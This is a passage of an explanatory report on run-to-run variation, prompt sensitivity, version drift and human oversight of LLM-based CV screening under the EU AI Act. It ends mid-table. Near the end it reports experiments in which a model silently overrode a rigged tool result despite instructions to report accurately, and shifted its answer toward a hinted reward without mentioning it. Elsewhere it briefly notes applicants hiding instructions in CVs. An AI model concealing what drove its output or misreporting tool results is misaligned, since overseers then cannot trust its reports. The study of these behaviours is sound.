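vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running open models, now have modes that aim to remove the effect of other requests on a model's output. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested both modes by comparing logits bit by bit while changing the batch size, cutting prompts into pieces, or letting the software reuse earlier calculations. With the model Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. SGLang's mode passed with one routine for attention, the step that combines information from earlier tokens, but not with another. With Gemma 3 4B, every configuration of both programs failed some comparisons of every kind. A failed comparison does not always mean the text differs, because a tiny change in a logit matters only when candidate tokens are nearly tied.

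Qin and colleagues also built Vosti, a program with a computer-checked proof that other requests cannot affect a result. It passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It currently runs on a single processor and is slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang. The guarantee applies only while the model, hardware and software stay the same.

Slower output is the main obstacle to wider use of deterministic modes. *CoRun* (2026) reports that routines unaffected by batch size can cut a server's text output by up to 74%. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed a deterministic answer slowed a batch of eleven by 56%, because all eleven had to use the slower routines. *LLM-42* suggests this is one reason companies largely reserve deterministic modes for debugging and verification. Both papers propose faster methods, so the slowdown may shrink.

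The bank could use one of these modes if it ran an open model itself. As long as it sends CVs to a closed model on the developer's servers, it can use only the modes the developer offers.

### New versions under the same name

A developer can also replace the model. Joshi and colleagues note that cloud providers may release a new version under an existing name without announcing it. They report that OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and that it has offered an identifier in its responses to help customers track such changes.

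Sunkavalli's essay study compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average score for the same Portuguese essays differed within every pair. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the differences ranged from 19 points, between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, to 133 points, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the stricter Sonnet 4.6. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was 125 points more lenient than Nova Lite. These versions all had different names, so the study shows how much switching models can change scores, but not how often companies switch them silently.

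A shift of 133 points on that scale corresponds to about 13 points on the bank's scale. An applicant who used to average 70 would then average 57 and almost never reach the shortlist. The recruiter could not discover this by running the CV again, because the new run would also use the new model. Sunkavalli found that scoring the same 20 essays under each version was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, while the smallest shift needed about 100.

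The effect on individual decisions can also be large. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three LLMs, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, assessed the same CVs and disagreed on the final judgment for 39% of them. GPT-5.1 assessed the CVs most favorably.

### Whether determinism hides useful variation

Joshi and colleagues think forcing identical outputs is a mistake because an LLM assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and showing only one hides how uncertain the choice was. In their experiments, single deterministic runs underestimated how often models failed when someone reworded the prompt, and missed rare but dangerous outputs that appeared only after many samples. If the bank's screener always returned 63, the bank would not see that 67 was almost as likely.

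This is a good argument against judging a tool by a single greedy run, but a weaker one against deterministic serving. Qin and colleagues define serving as deterministic if the same prompt and the same state of the random number generator always give the same result. An operator can still change the seed, so the bank could score each CV with nine different seeds, look at the spread, and later reproduce any of the nine scores exactly. It would lose only the variation due to server traffic, which has nothing to do with the applicant.

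Turning sampling off removes useful information but apparently doesn't change the overall level of the scores much. For the eleven models that Sunkavalli compared at temperatures 0 and 0.7, the average score differed by at most 9 points out of 1,000.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish bitwise determinism from the two looser goals of keeping the probabilities of different outputs the same and keeping their meaning the same. Deterministic software with varied seeds is compatible with both. For a CV screener, the looser goals are closer to what the applicant needs, because a changed shortlist does harm even though a reworded justification need not.

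### Repeatable and still wrong

Besides the two OpenAI models, Ul Haq and colleagues tested two decision models, which choose among fixed answers without generating text. One of them, Laya, scored each CV identically in all seven runs. But judged against existing labels, it could hardly tell suitable applicants from unsuitable ones. Given one of each, it would rank the suitable applicant higher about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

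The other decision model, JEV, was nearly repeatable, with a standard deviation of half a point. Its corresponding figure was 63%, close to the 64% and 65% of the much more variable GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In this comparison, greater stability made little difference to accuracy.

Laya's scores were also sensitive to small changes in a CV. When one line giving a name or a demographic attribute was added, between 12% and 24% of the CVs in the top five dropped out of it, depending on the line. Two applicants with equal qualifications rarely submit the same text, so a guarantee that covers only identical inputs protects them very little.

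Rewording the instructions can also change the output. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) measures the reliability of LLM ratings for labour-market research on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. When only the seed changed, the reliability of a single rating was 0.962 with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.891 with GPT-4o. When the prompt wording changed, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.845. The models differ, so this is only a rough comparison. Sunkavalli found that the effect also depends on the language. Paraphrasing the grading instructions changed the order of the LLMs from strictest to most lenient only slightly for Portuguese essays but considerably for English ones.

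Even the order of the documents can change the result. Roy and colleagues showed their four models pairs of CVs, and all four picked the stronger CV significantly more often when it came second. The bank's tool avoids this problem by scoring each CV separately, but layout or phrasing could still affect its scores. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) points out that a change in presentation can also correct a wrong decision.

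### How often decisions change

A standard deviation measures how much scores vary, but applicants care about whether the decision changes. To measure this, Ul Haq and colleagues calculated a flip rate, the share of runs in which a CV's pass-or-fail result differed from its most common result. With a pass mark of 50, the flip rate was 5.6% for GPT-6 Luna and 1.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Other pass marks gave similar rates for GPT-6 Luna, with a maximum of 6.0%.

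Shortlists changed far more. The researchers averaged each CV's scores over the seven runs, took the best five for each job, and checked how many were missing from the top five in a single run. On average, 30% were missing with GPT-6 Luna and 18% with GPT-6.1 Sol, or roughly one and a half applicants and one applicant per shortlist. Because applicants compete for places, a small change in score can swap two who are near the cut-off. Ties at the cut-off also contributed.

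This noise makes discrimination harder to detect. Adding a name or demographic attribute to the CVs removed 25% to 50% of the candidates in GPT-6 Luna's top five, but running the unchanged CVs again removed 30%. An auditor who compares one run with the name and one without cannot tell how much of the difference is bias.

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested models on deliberately difficult cases, using 500 decisions in which judges of a US federal appeals court had disagreed. Each model was given a summary of the facts and both sides' arguments and asked which party should win. Each question was repeated 20 times at temperature 0. Claude 3.5 changed its answer about who should win at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

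These figures are not comparable with the flip rates for CVs, because one different answer out of 20 was enough to count a question as unstable. The models are also from 2024, so the reason for the changes may be a more lasting finding than the figures. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis. The models had weighed the same arguments differently, so a lawyer who saw only one answer would have had no reason to suspect that the next run might favour the other side.

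For mental health care, the evidence comes from simulated counselling sessions. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) measures the reliability of four LLM evaluators using the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between the things being scored. It ranged from 0.33 to 0.96, depending on the evaluator and the quality it was rating. Some scores were systematically higher than human experts' scores, and high reliability did not guarantee agreement with the experts.

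*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) applies the same measure to two small, older OpenAI models that rated answers 50 times. The results were 0.58 and 0.77, so measurement error accounted for 42% and 23% of the variance, respectively.

### The calculation at the threshold

An overall flip rate, like overall accuracy, can hide a high risk for applicants near the threshold. An applicant's risk depends on how far their average score is from the threshold, relative to how much their scores vary.

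Suppose an applicant's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 62 and a standard deviation of 6. The bank's threshold of 65 is then half a standard deviation above the mean, and 31% of runs reach it. If two applicants submit identical CVs, the probability that one passes and the other fails is 2 × 0.31 × 0.69, or 43%.

The bank could run each CV several times and use the average. If the runs are independent, averaging $n$ of them divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$. The probability of passing is then

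$$p = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{65-62}{6/\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a certain value. The probability that two identical CVs get different results is $2p(1-p)$.

| Runs averaged | Standard deviation of the average | Applicant passes | Identical CVs get different results | Applicant fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 31% | 43% | 69% |
| 4 | 3 | 16% | 27% | 84% |
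| 9 | 2 | 7% | 12% | 93% |
| 25 | 1.2 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 99.4% |

A standard deviation of 6 is higher than the averages that Ul Haq and colleagues measured. With single runs, two identical CVs would get different results 36% of the time with GPT-6 Luna and about 4% with GPT-6.1 Sol. The choice of model can therefore matter as much as averaging over several runs.

Nine runs would also be affordable. At the prices in the same study, scoring a thousand CVs nine times would cost about $7 with GPT-6 Luna and $87 with GPT-6.1 Sol. However, the runs have to vary independently. At temperature 0, all nine might return the same score, and their average would be no better than a single run.

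Averaging also cannot help an applicant whose mean score is exactly at the threshold of 65. Half of the averages will be above the threshold and half below, however many runs the bank averages. Close cases may be common, since *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) says many applicants probably cluster near the decision boundary when a company screens very large numbers of CVs.

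A wrong mean is the more serious problem. Suppose the applicant deserves a 70, but the model averages 62 because it consistently undervalues a foreign degree. A single run wrongly rejects this applicant 69% of the time, the average of nine runs 93% of the time, and the average of 25 runs almost always. Repetition "sharpens a biased estimate", in Sunkavalli's words, because averaging reduces the random variation that would sometimes have led to the right decision.

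Such a bias can be large. In the essay study, Amazon's Nova Lite graded the Portuguese essays 148 points lower on average than the human graders did. With a pass mark of 600, it failed 56% of all essays despite their passing human scores. When Sunkavalli corrected the offset using 100 essays with human grades, this share fell to 10%, but another 16% of essays now passed when they should have failed. These percentages are approximate because the human grades came from practice websites and contain errors. They still suggest that comparing scores with human judgments can correct an error that rerunning the model would not fix.

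### Agreement and semantic entropy as warning signs

Repeated runs can also show which outputs deserve a closer look. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of runs that give the most common answer. If 14 out of 20 runs favour one party in a legal case, agreement is 70%. For a CV screener, the bank could use the share of runs that score on each side of the threshold, or the standard deviation of the scores.

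Agreement is harder to measure for written justifications, because two texts can differ in every sentence and still make the same point. Semantic entropy deals with this by comparing meanings. The software generates several answers to the same prompt and groups those that mean the same, usually with the help of another language model. "No degree in finance" and "lacks a finance qualification" would go into one group. It then calculates

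$$H = -\sum_c P(c)\log_2 P(c)$$

where $P(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If all the answers mean the same, the entropy is 0. A split of 14 to 6 gives 0.88, and an even split between two meanings gives 1. More groups can raise it further.

High entropy means another run could easily have given the recruiter a different reason. This does not prove the answer is wrong, since the applicant may be a borderline case. The grouping can also go wrong if the second model treats two different reasons as the same.

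Fu and colleagues suggest that the token probabilities from a single run might be enough to estimate how much rounding could affect an output. This would take less computation than repeating the run, but the interface that Ul Haq and colleagues used does not provide these probabilities for the two OpenAI models.

Low entropy is much less informative than high entropy. If the model overlooks a candidate's degree in every run, all its justifications agree and the entropy is 0. In Roy and colleagues' tests, MiniMax-M3 recommended shortlisting the engineer's weakened CV in every run, so its recommendation would have looked completely reliable if judged by agreement.

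The legal experiment also shows that a more stable model is not necessarily more accurate. Claude 3.5 was by far the most stable of the three main models, but it picked the party that had won in 53% of its answers, compared with 54% for the much less stable GPT-4o. The questions were hard enough for judges to disagree, so high scores were unlikely. But a lawyer who took stability as a sign of accuracy would have preferred Claude 3.5, even though it was no more accurate than GPT-4o.

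Asking several models can expose errors specific to one of them, but models can also share errors. In the same experiment, pairs of models agreed on 70% to 79% of answers, while no model agreed with the courts on more than 54%. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that similar training data may be one reason, and that their own summaries may have favoured one side. In either case, a second model could repeat the first one's mistake, and the recruiter would see two matching answers.

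## Controls set before the model generates

Repeated runs can produce the same wrong score and a second model can repeat the first one's mistake, so checks on the output will not catch every error. The bank can also prevent errors by choosing which CVs go to the model and under what conditions. Some of these choices belong to the provider, here the bank's software team, and others to the deployer, its HR department.

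Most controls set before generation, such as the prompt, the temperature and the model version, only change how likely each output is, because the software still draws each token from a set of probabilities. Suppose a better prompt cuts the share of runs in which the model overlooks a degree from 10% to 2%. In a batch of 600 CVs that all list a degree, the model would still overlook about 12, and a reviewer could not tell from the settings which ones. Stricter controls can enforce an output format, which makes some outputs impossible, or send a CV straight to a recruiter, so that the model generates nothing for it.

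### Not using the system

In its guide to human oversight, Spain's AI supervisory agency AESIA (2025) describes "human command" as the ability to decide how and when to use an AI system, including not using it in a particular situation. The HR department can decide this for a whole vacancy, a category of applicants or a single CV. The software team can help by stating in the instructions for use which kinds of CV it never tested.

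In practice, recruiters can easily lose the choice not to use the tool. If it scores every CV on upload, the recruiter sees the score before noticing that an applicant's career is unusual, and can then only disregard the score. The tool therefore needs a hold before scoring, and HR needs written rules for applying it, because nobody can spot an unusual CV without opening it. Recruiters should also use the same criteria as the tool, or applicants could face a stricter standard just because a person read their CV.

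### Checking the input

AESIA's guide gives the example of an insulin pump with a faulty sensor. The AI system receives wrong blood values and proposes a wrong dose, and the patient injects it without a doctor checking it. In CV screening, the parser could drop the right-hand column of a two-column CV, and the model would then score an applicant who seems to have no qualifications.

The software team can build checks for unreadable files, hidden text, and extracted text that is much shorter than the original. Punzi and colleagues would also ask a provider which languages the system supports, how it translates, and how the provider verified the translations. HR decides how to handle a CV that fails a check, for example by asking the applicant for another file. These checks catch only the problems that somebody foresaw, and they do not show whether the information in a well-formatted CV is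 true.

### Writing instructions the model will follow

The software team writes the system prompt, and HR supplies the criteria for each job. If the bank had bought the tool, rewriting the prompt could make the bank its provider, because under the European Commission's *Article 25* entry, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. A vendor therefore has good reason to specify which parts of the prompt customers may edit.

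Models do not follow instructions reliably, especially when they are given many at once. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), five models wrote short essays while following between 10 and 160 rules that software could check, mostly about words to include or avoid. By 80 rules, practically no essay from any model followed them all. This was true in all four prompt formats and whether the rules were in the system prompt or the user's message.

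Arithmetic explains much of the decline. If a model follows each rule 95% of the time and the failures are independent, it follows every rule in a set of ten in 60% of runs ($0.95^{10}$) and every rule in a set of 80 in less than 2%. The measure is strict, since a single forbidden word makes an essay fail, and a recruiter might not care about that word. But a bank that adds a rule to its prompt after every complaint should expect the model to break some of the rules.

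Conflicting instructions are even harder for models to follow. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) summarises a 2025 test by Geng and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the higher-priority instruction 20.3% of the time and GPT-4o 47.0%. Both models date from 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models. The problem still matters for a CV screener, because an applicant can create a conflict by hiding an instruction in a CV.

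*The Compliance Gap* also distinguishes instructions about the output from instructions about the process. A word counter can check whether a justification has fewer than 100 words. But if the prompt tells the model to ignore the applicant's name, a reviewer cannot tell from the output whether it did. Deleting the name before the run is a stronger control because it does not depend on the model following an instruction, although other details may still reveal the applicant's sex or origin.

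### How far wording shifts the answers

Even when a model follows the instructions, its answers can depend on their wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes two 2024 studies of this effect. Mizrahi and colleagues evaluated 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the prompt changed both the models' scores and their ranking. Cao and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B-chat scored about 9% with its worst prompt and 55% with its best. According to *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), Cao's team also found that the worst wording was often impossible to predict.

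Prompt sensitivity persists, but some models are less sensitive than others. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 open models and measured interactions, meaning the joint effects of several parts of the prompt on the model's output. Small changes to a prompt could strongly disturb these interactions even when the answer stayed the same. An unchanged score on one CV is therefore weak evidence that two prompts are equivalent. Models were less sensitive if they were larger, had supervised fine-tuning (extra training on example answers), or received worked examples in the prompt. The bank can choose a larger model and add a few scored CVs to the prompt as examples, though an unrepresentative example could bias all the scores.

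*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that models show different patterns of sensitivity to prompt changes on objective and subjective questions, and suggests that they may treat small changes in a subjective question as cues about how to respond. "How suitable is this applicant?" leaves more room for such cues than "Does this CV list a finance degree?", which has a correct answer. Before release, the software team should therefore run several wordings of its actual scoring question on the same CVs, because good results from one wording and a handful of CVs may be due to luck.

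### Supplying documents and restricting the answer

The model also needs the job's requirements. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. The bank could use this to supply the job description and the bank's rules on recognising foreign degrees. The software team builds the search, and HR usually maintains the documents.

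If the search misses the rule on foreign degrees, the model scores applicants without it, and the model may misapply the rule even when the search finds it. The documents being searched can also change while everything else stays fixed. Schnurr (2026) notes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that a company may fine-tune a model only once but update its retrieval data continuously. An edit to the job description on Wednesday could give Thursday's applicants different scores from Tuesday's. Using one saved copy of the documents for each vacancy prevents this.

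The software team also controls the answer format. It can ask the model for a number, or use software that sets the probability of every token that breaks the format to zero and rescales the rest. Suppose the model gives "63" a probability of 50%, "67" 30%, and the start of a sentence saying that the file is unreadable 20%. If the software allows only numbers, the probability of "63" rises to 62.5% and that of "67" to 37.5%. The output is then always a valid score, even for a CV the model could not read. The format should therefore allow "cannot assess" as an answer.

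Restrictions can also make the answer worse. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) found that models sometimes perform worse on a task when they must also meet a constraint, such as a required format. The bank should test the scores in the format it will use for real applicants.

### Fixing the temperature and the model version

The provider sets the temperature if the developer's interface allows it. The setting that the software team tested is usually best, but a very low temperature would defeat the purpose of averaging several runs.

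Version pinning means requesting one specific version of a model instead of a general name that the developer can point to a newer version. *Annex IV* of the Act requires the provider's technical documentation to record the system's version, the versions of relevant software and any requirements for updates. Pinning also preserves the version's known errors, and it works only as long as the developer keeps that version available. Even then, rounding on the server can change an output.

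Punzi and colleagues suggest that providers document version control and fallback mechanisms as evidence that they have prepared for failures in a third-party model. A fallback can itself cause errors. If the tool switches to another company's model during an outage, a threshold of 65 may become much stricter or more lenient. A CV screener can usually wait a few hours, so queuing applications is safer than switching models.

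### Sending cases to a person

Routing rules send some cases to a person because the result is uncertain or the stakes are high. The software team builds the mechanism, while HR chooses the cut-offs and provides the staff. The rules can use the model's confidence as one signal. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* cites earlier research showing that more confident answers tend to be more stable when the prompt changes. If the developer does not provide token probabilities, the bank can use the spread of repeated scores instead.

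Both signals miss cases where the model is consistently wrong, so the CVs sent to a person should include a random sample of clear rejections. Routing can also fail for lack of staff. If the rules select 150 of 600 CVs and each takes ten minutes to read, the recruiter needs 25 hours. A recruiter who has only an afternoon will skim them.

### What the model's developer has to disclose

To set these controls well, the software team needs to know how the model behaves. *Article 53* requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give companies that build on it enough information to have a "good understanding" of its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties. *Annex XII* lists the minimum that this information must include. *Annex XI* covers the fuller documentation that the developer must give the Commission's AI Office and national authorities on request.

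| Information about the model | Who is entitled to it |
|---|---|
| Intended tasks, suitable types of AI system, acceptable use policy | The bank and the authorities |
| Architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats | The bank and the authorities |
| Type and origin of training data, and how the developer curated it | The bank and the authorities |
| Training methods, main design choices and the reasons for them | The authorities |
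| Methods for detecting unsuitable data and identifiable biases | The authorities |
| Evaluation results | The authorities |
| Variation between runs, accuracy at scoring CVs | Neither annex lists it |

The acceptable use policy is the first thing to check, because the developer may prohibit using the model in recruitment. Most of the other material does little to help the bank set a threshold or warn a recruiter about a specific weakness.

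The bank could argue that a "good understanding" requires more than the minimum, but Article 53 also protects trade secrets. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models includes a *Model Documentation Form*, which marks who should receive each item. Only authorities receive the description of the developer's measures for detecting bias in the training data. The form lists assessing high-risk systems built on another company's model as one reason for such access. An authority investigating the bank's screener could therefore read information about the model that the bank lacked when it built the tool.

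Punzi and colleagues conclude that the Code leaves the information gap largely open. Harmonised standards might eventually narrow it, but the European Parliament reported in October 2026 that the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

Article 53 exempts developers of free and open-source models from both documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. With such a model, the bank might receive less documentation, but it could run the model itself, keep a version indefinitely and examine its internal calculations.

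### What a contract can add

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendments added "AI model" to the list of items a supplier might provide. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported in April that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend cooperation duties to developers of general-purpose models.

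Schnurr suggests that such agreements could require the developer to say how performance varies between inputs and over time, what might make it deteriorate, and how the developer measured it. They could also require the developer to share relevant logs. Schnurr recommends that the developer send information about updates without waiting for a request, since the customer may not know that anything has changed. For the bank, the most useful clause would probably be one requiring advance notice before the developer retires a version.

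On Schnurr's reading, a supplier under this duty can still decline requests that are not necessary for a specific obligation under the Act, and should be able to exclude high-risk uses in its terms. Schnurr also proposes limiting the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. If the bank reaches the model through a cloud company, it would then have to get the information through that company. These recommendations are not settled law, and they came out of a think-tank project with support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from narrow duties. Schnurr says someone still needs to work out what information suppliers should provide for human oversight under Article 14.

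A single bank also has little bargaining power against a large AI developer. The AI Office can publish voluntary contract templates, but Punzi and colleagues report that it has not yet done so. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* include a version for high-risk AI. According to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*, they are non-binding templates from March 2025 for public bodies that buy AI systems. The bank could borrow from them but would have to adapt them to a contract for an AI model.

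Without a good contract, the software team cannot tell the recruiter why the model marks down a certain degree, whether its developer tested for that bias, or whether other customers have found the same problem. The team can still measure some of the model's behaviour with an ablation test, which Punzi and colleagues list as possible evidence. It removes one attribute from a set of CVs and records how the scores change. The team could then state in the recruiter's manual, for example, that replacing a foreign university with a local one raises scores by four points on average. This would warn the recruiter about the effect but not explain its cause.

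### Setting up the CV screener

The bank now has to turn these controls into rules. Four groups of applications go straight to a recruiter without a score:

- CVs that fail an input check, if a new file does not solve the problem
- CVs in a language or format that the software team has not tested
- applications from people who ask for an adjustment because of a disability
- all applications for vacancies with fewer than 30 applicants

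The tool scores each remaining CV nine times and averages the scores. A recruiter then reads all CVs with an average from 55 up to the threshold of 65, all CVs for which any run returned "cannot assess", and a random sample of those with an average below 55. With GPT-6 Luna's typical standard deviation of 4.1 points, the average of nine runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4. An applicant whose long-run average is exactly 65 would therefore fall below 62 less than 2% of the time. Random variation alone would justify a review band of about three points. The other seven points allow for consistent errors, such as undervaluing a degree.

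For each vacancy, the bank fixes the model version, system prompt, examples, job description, answer format, temperature, number of runs and threshold. If someone has to change one of these partway through, the tool rescores all applicants so that everyone competes under the same conditions.

The software team keeps a test set of 100 CVs that experienced recruiters have already assessed. It runs the set every week, because a developer may change something without notice, and also whenever one of these things happens:

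- The developer announces a new version or the retirement of the current one.
- Someone changes the prompt, parser, retrieval documents, answer format or another fixed setting.
- HR wants to use the tool for a new type of job or a new language.
- The average score or the share of CVs sent to recruiters shifts noticeably without an obvious reason.
- A complaint or the random sample reveals an error that could affect other applicants.

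The team compares the new scores with the previous scores to detect a change, and with the recruiters' assessments to see whether the scores got better or worse. In Sunkavalli's essay study, about 100 texts were enough to detect even the smallest shift between model versions, which makes 100 CVs a reasonable starting point. Scoring them nine times with GPT-6 Luna would cost about 70 cents, so the main expense is the recruiters' time for the original assessments. Each new type of job or language needs its own test CVs, because the old ones don't cover it. If a new configuration fails the test, the bank keeps the old one or, if the developer has already withdrawn the old model, sends all CVs to recruiters.

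## Interpreting an output after it is generated

The bank's weekly test measures how its screener performs on 100 CVs, but the recruiter has to judge one applicant at a time. One CV, for example, has an average score of 62, which puts it in the review band. The recruiter's screen shows the nine scores behind the average and nine short justifications, most of which mention a year without a job.

### What it says, whether it is right, and why

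The recruiter may want to know what this output means, whether it is right, and why the model produced it. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflicting result, despite instructions to report results accurately. A user could understand the answer and confirm it on a calculator, yet wrongly believe that it came from the tool.

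Point (c) of Article 14(4) requires that the overseer can "correctly interpret" the output. The overseer must at least understand what the output means, so the recruiter has to know that 62 is the average of nine runs and which criteria the model received. Being able to judge whether the output is right matters more for points (a) and (d), because a recruiter who cannot recognise an error has no sound basis for overriding the output.

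It is less clear whether point (c) also covers why the model produced the output. Under the European Commission's text, the overseer has to interpret the output, not the model, and "interpretation tools" are only an example of what to take into account. On this reading, the provider has to explain why the model produced a score only if the explanation helps the recruiter understand the score. The word "correctly" counts against a tool that gives plausible but false reasons, since the recruiter would understand the score better without it. One could still argue that the legislators had causes in mind, because "interpretation tools" resembles "interpretability", the research field that studies how models reach their outputs.

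The available tools address different questions, and some need access that customers of a closed model do not have.

| Tool | Question it addresses | What the bank needs |
|---|---|---|
| Checking against sources | Is it right? | The CV and the job description |
| Stated confidence | Is it right? | An extra question in the prompt, or token probabilities |
| The model's own explanation | What does it say? | Only the output |
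| Visible reasoning | Why, in part | A developer that shows it |
| Counterfactual test | Why? | Repeated runs on an edited CV |
| Feature attribution | Why? | Many more runs, or access to the model's internal calculations |
| Internal activity as text | Why? | Access to the model's internal calculations |

### Checking the output against the CV

To verify a justification, the recruiter splits it into separate claims, such as "no finance degree" or "three years in credit risk", and checks each against the CV. The tool can speed this up by prompting the model to quote a supporting line from the CV for each claim. Ordinary code can then confirm that the quoted words appear in the CV, but the recruiter still has to read them because they may not support the claim.

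A second model can also do the comparison. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from machine-written descriptions of texts and judge each claim against the text. They found the judge generally reliable, though it sometimes misclassified claims. Claims about the general theme were supported by the text more often than specific details such as names and quotations. If justifications of CV scores follow the same pattern, a recruiter with little time should check the dates, employers and degrees first.

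This method works poorly for omissions. If the model overlooks a master's degree, every sentence of its justification can still be true, and the recruiter will notice the omission only by reading the CV, preferably before the justification. A newer model can omit more than its predecessor. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on one of the company's coding tests because it was more likely to leave key facts out of its answers.

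Some claims are also judgements, such as "limited leadership potential", which no line of the CV can confirm. The CV cannot settle whether a year without a job should count against a credit analyst, so the recruiter needs the bank's own criteria to decide that.

### Confidence and guessing

The bank could have the model output a confidence percentage with each score. These percentages are useful if they are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the scores given 80% confidence are right. The software team can check this on its test CVs by comparing the percentages with how often the experienced recruiters agreed with the scores. Without this check, the recruiter has little reason to trust a percentage, since another run on the same CV may give 65% instead of 80%.

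Token probabilities are an alternative when the developer provides them, but they measure only how likely the software is to write a given output. If "63" has a probability of 73%, the software will write "63" in about 73% of runs, but that does not mean there is a 73% chance that the applicant deserves a 63.

Rounding on the server also shifts these figures slightly, and Fu and colleagues found shifts of similar size for all the models and processors they tested. If the bank sent every output with a confidence below 0.70 to a recruiter, an output near 0.70 could be sent in one run but not in the next.

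Models differ widely in how often they guess when they do not know the answer. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported guess rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions on a broad range of topics. A month earlier, *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site Huxiu, gave rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for the more capable Gemini 4 Carbon.

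The guess rate counts only the questions that a model could not answer correctly. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. The one with a guess rate of 59% also gives about 24 wrong answers and declines to answer 16 times, so 28% of the answers a user sees are wrong. The one with a guess rate of 4% gives only one or two wrong answers, so about 3% of the answers a user sees are wrong.

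A model with broad knowledge can still guess often. GPT-6.2 Astra answered the second-highest share of these questions correctly, after Claude Fable 5.2. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed more often than Argon, but Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked it first on AA-Omniscience overall. A bank that chooses its model by general ability may therefore choose one that usually guesses when it lacks the answer.

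The test gives the software team a reason to check whether its model ever answers "cannot assess", although the test does not measure how often a model invents qualifications when it is given the CV. The team could submit 20 blank or garbled files with the input checks switched off and count how many receive a score.

### The model's own account

The recruiter could also ask the model why it gave this applicant 62. Like the original justification, the answer would be newly generated text that need not describe how the model calculated the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite earlier work by Lindsey in which models could sometimes report a concept that researchers had inserted into their internal activity. But a recruiter cannot rely on such reports, because they have no way to tell which ones are accurate.

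An experiment in the same paper shows that a model can fail to mention what decided its output. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number and added a line to the system prompt indicating that even numbers would earn a reward. Without this line, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. This was a toy setting, and the researchers describe the behaviour as brittle. But a CV screener's prompt also contains many details that could affect a score without appearing in the justification, such as the applicant's name or the order of the criteria.

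The nine justifications are therefore more useful as claims to check than as explanations of what caused the score. If eight of them mention the career gap, another run would probably mention it too, but this agreement does not make the reason true. The bank should avoid presenting the justifications as the model's reasons, because a fluent explanation can lead people to rely on a wrong score.

Many current models write out intermediate steps before the final answer. Unlike an explanation requested afterwards, this visible reasoning is part of the text from which the model generates the score. It can expose errors that the recruiter would otherwise miss. If the applicant's graduation year is 2003 in the reasoning but 2013 on the CV, the recruiter has found a mistake that may have affected the score. But reasoning without visible mistakes proves little, since the model may have relied on something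 it did not write down. Some developers also show customers only a summary of the reasoning. Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that as models become more capable, they do more of their reasoning without putting it into words, so visible reasoning is becoming weaker evidence of how they reach their answers.

### Testing the career gap

A counterfactual test works like an ablation test, but on one applicant's CV. It does not depend on what the model writes about itself. The software team makes a copy of the CV without the career gap, and the score rises from 62 to 66, above the threshold of 65.

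Whether this means anything depends on how much the scores vary. Suppose single runs have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 6 points for both versions of the CV, and the team runs each version $n$ times. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

The standard error is the typical size of the random error in the difference. The table shows the standard error for three different numbers of runs, assuming the team observes a 4-point difference each time.

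| Runs of each version | Standard error | Chance of a difference this large if the gap has no effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 64% | −12.6 to 20.6 |
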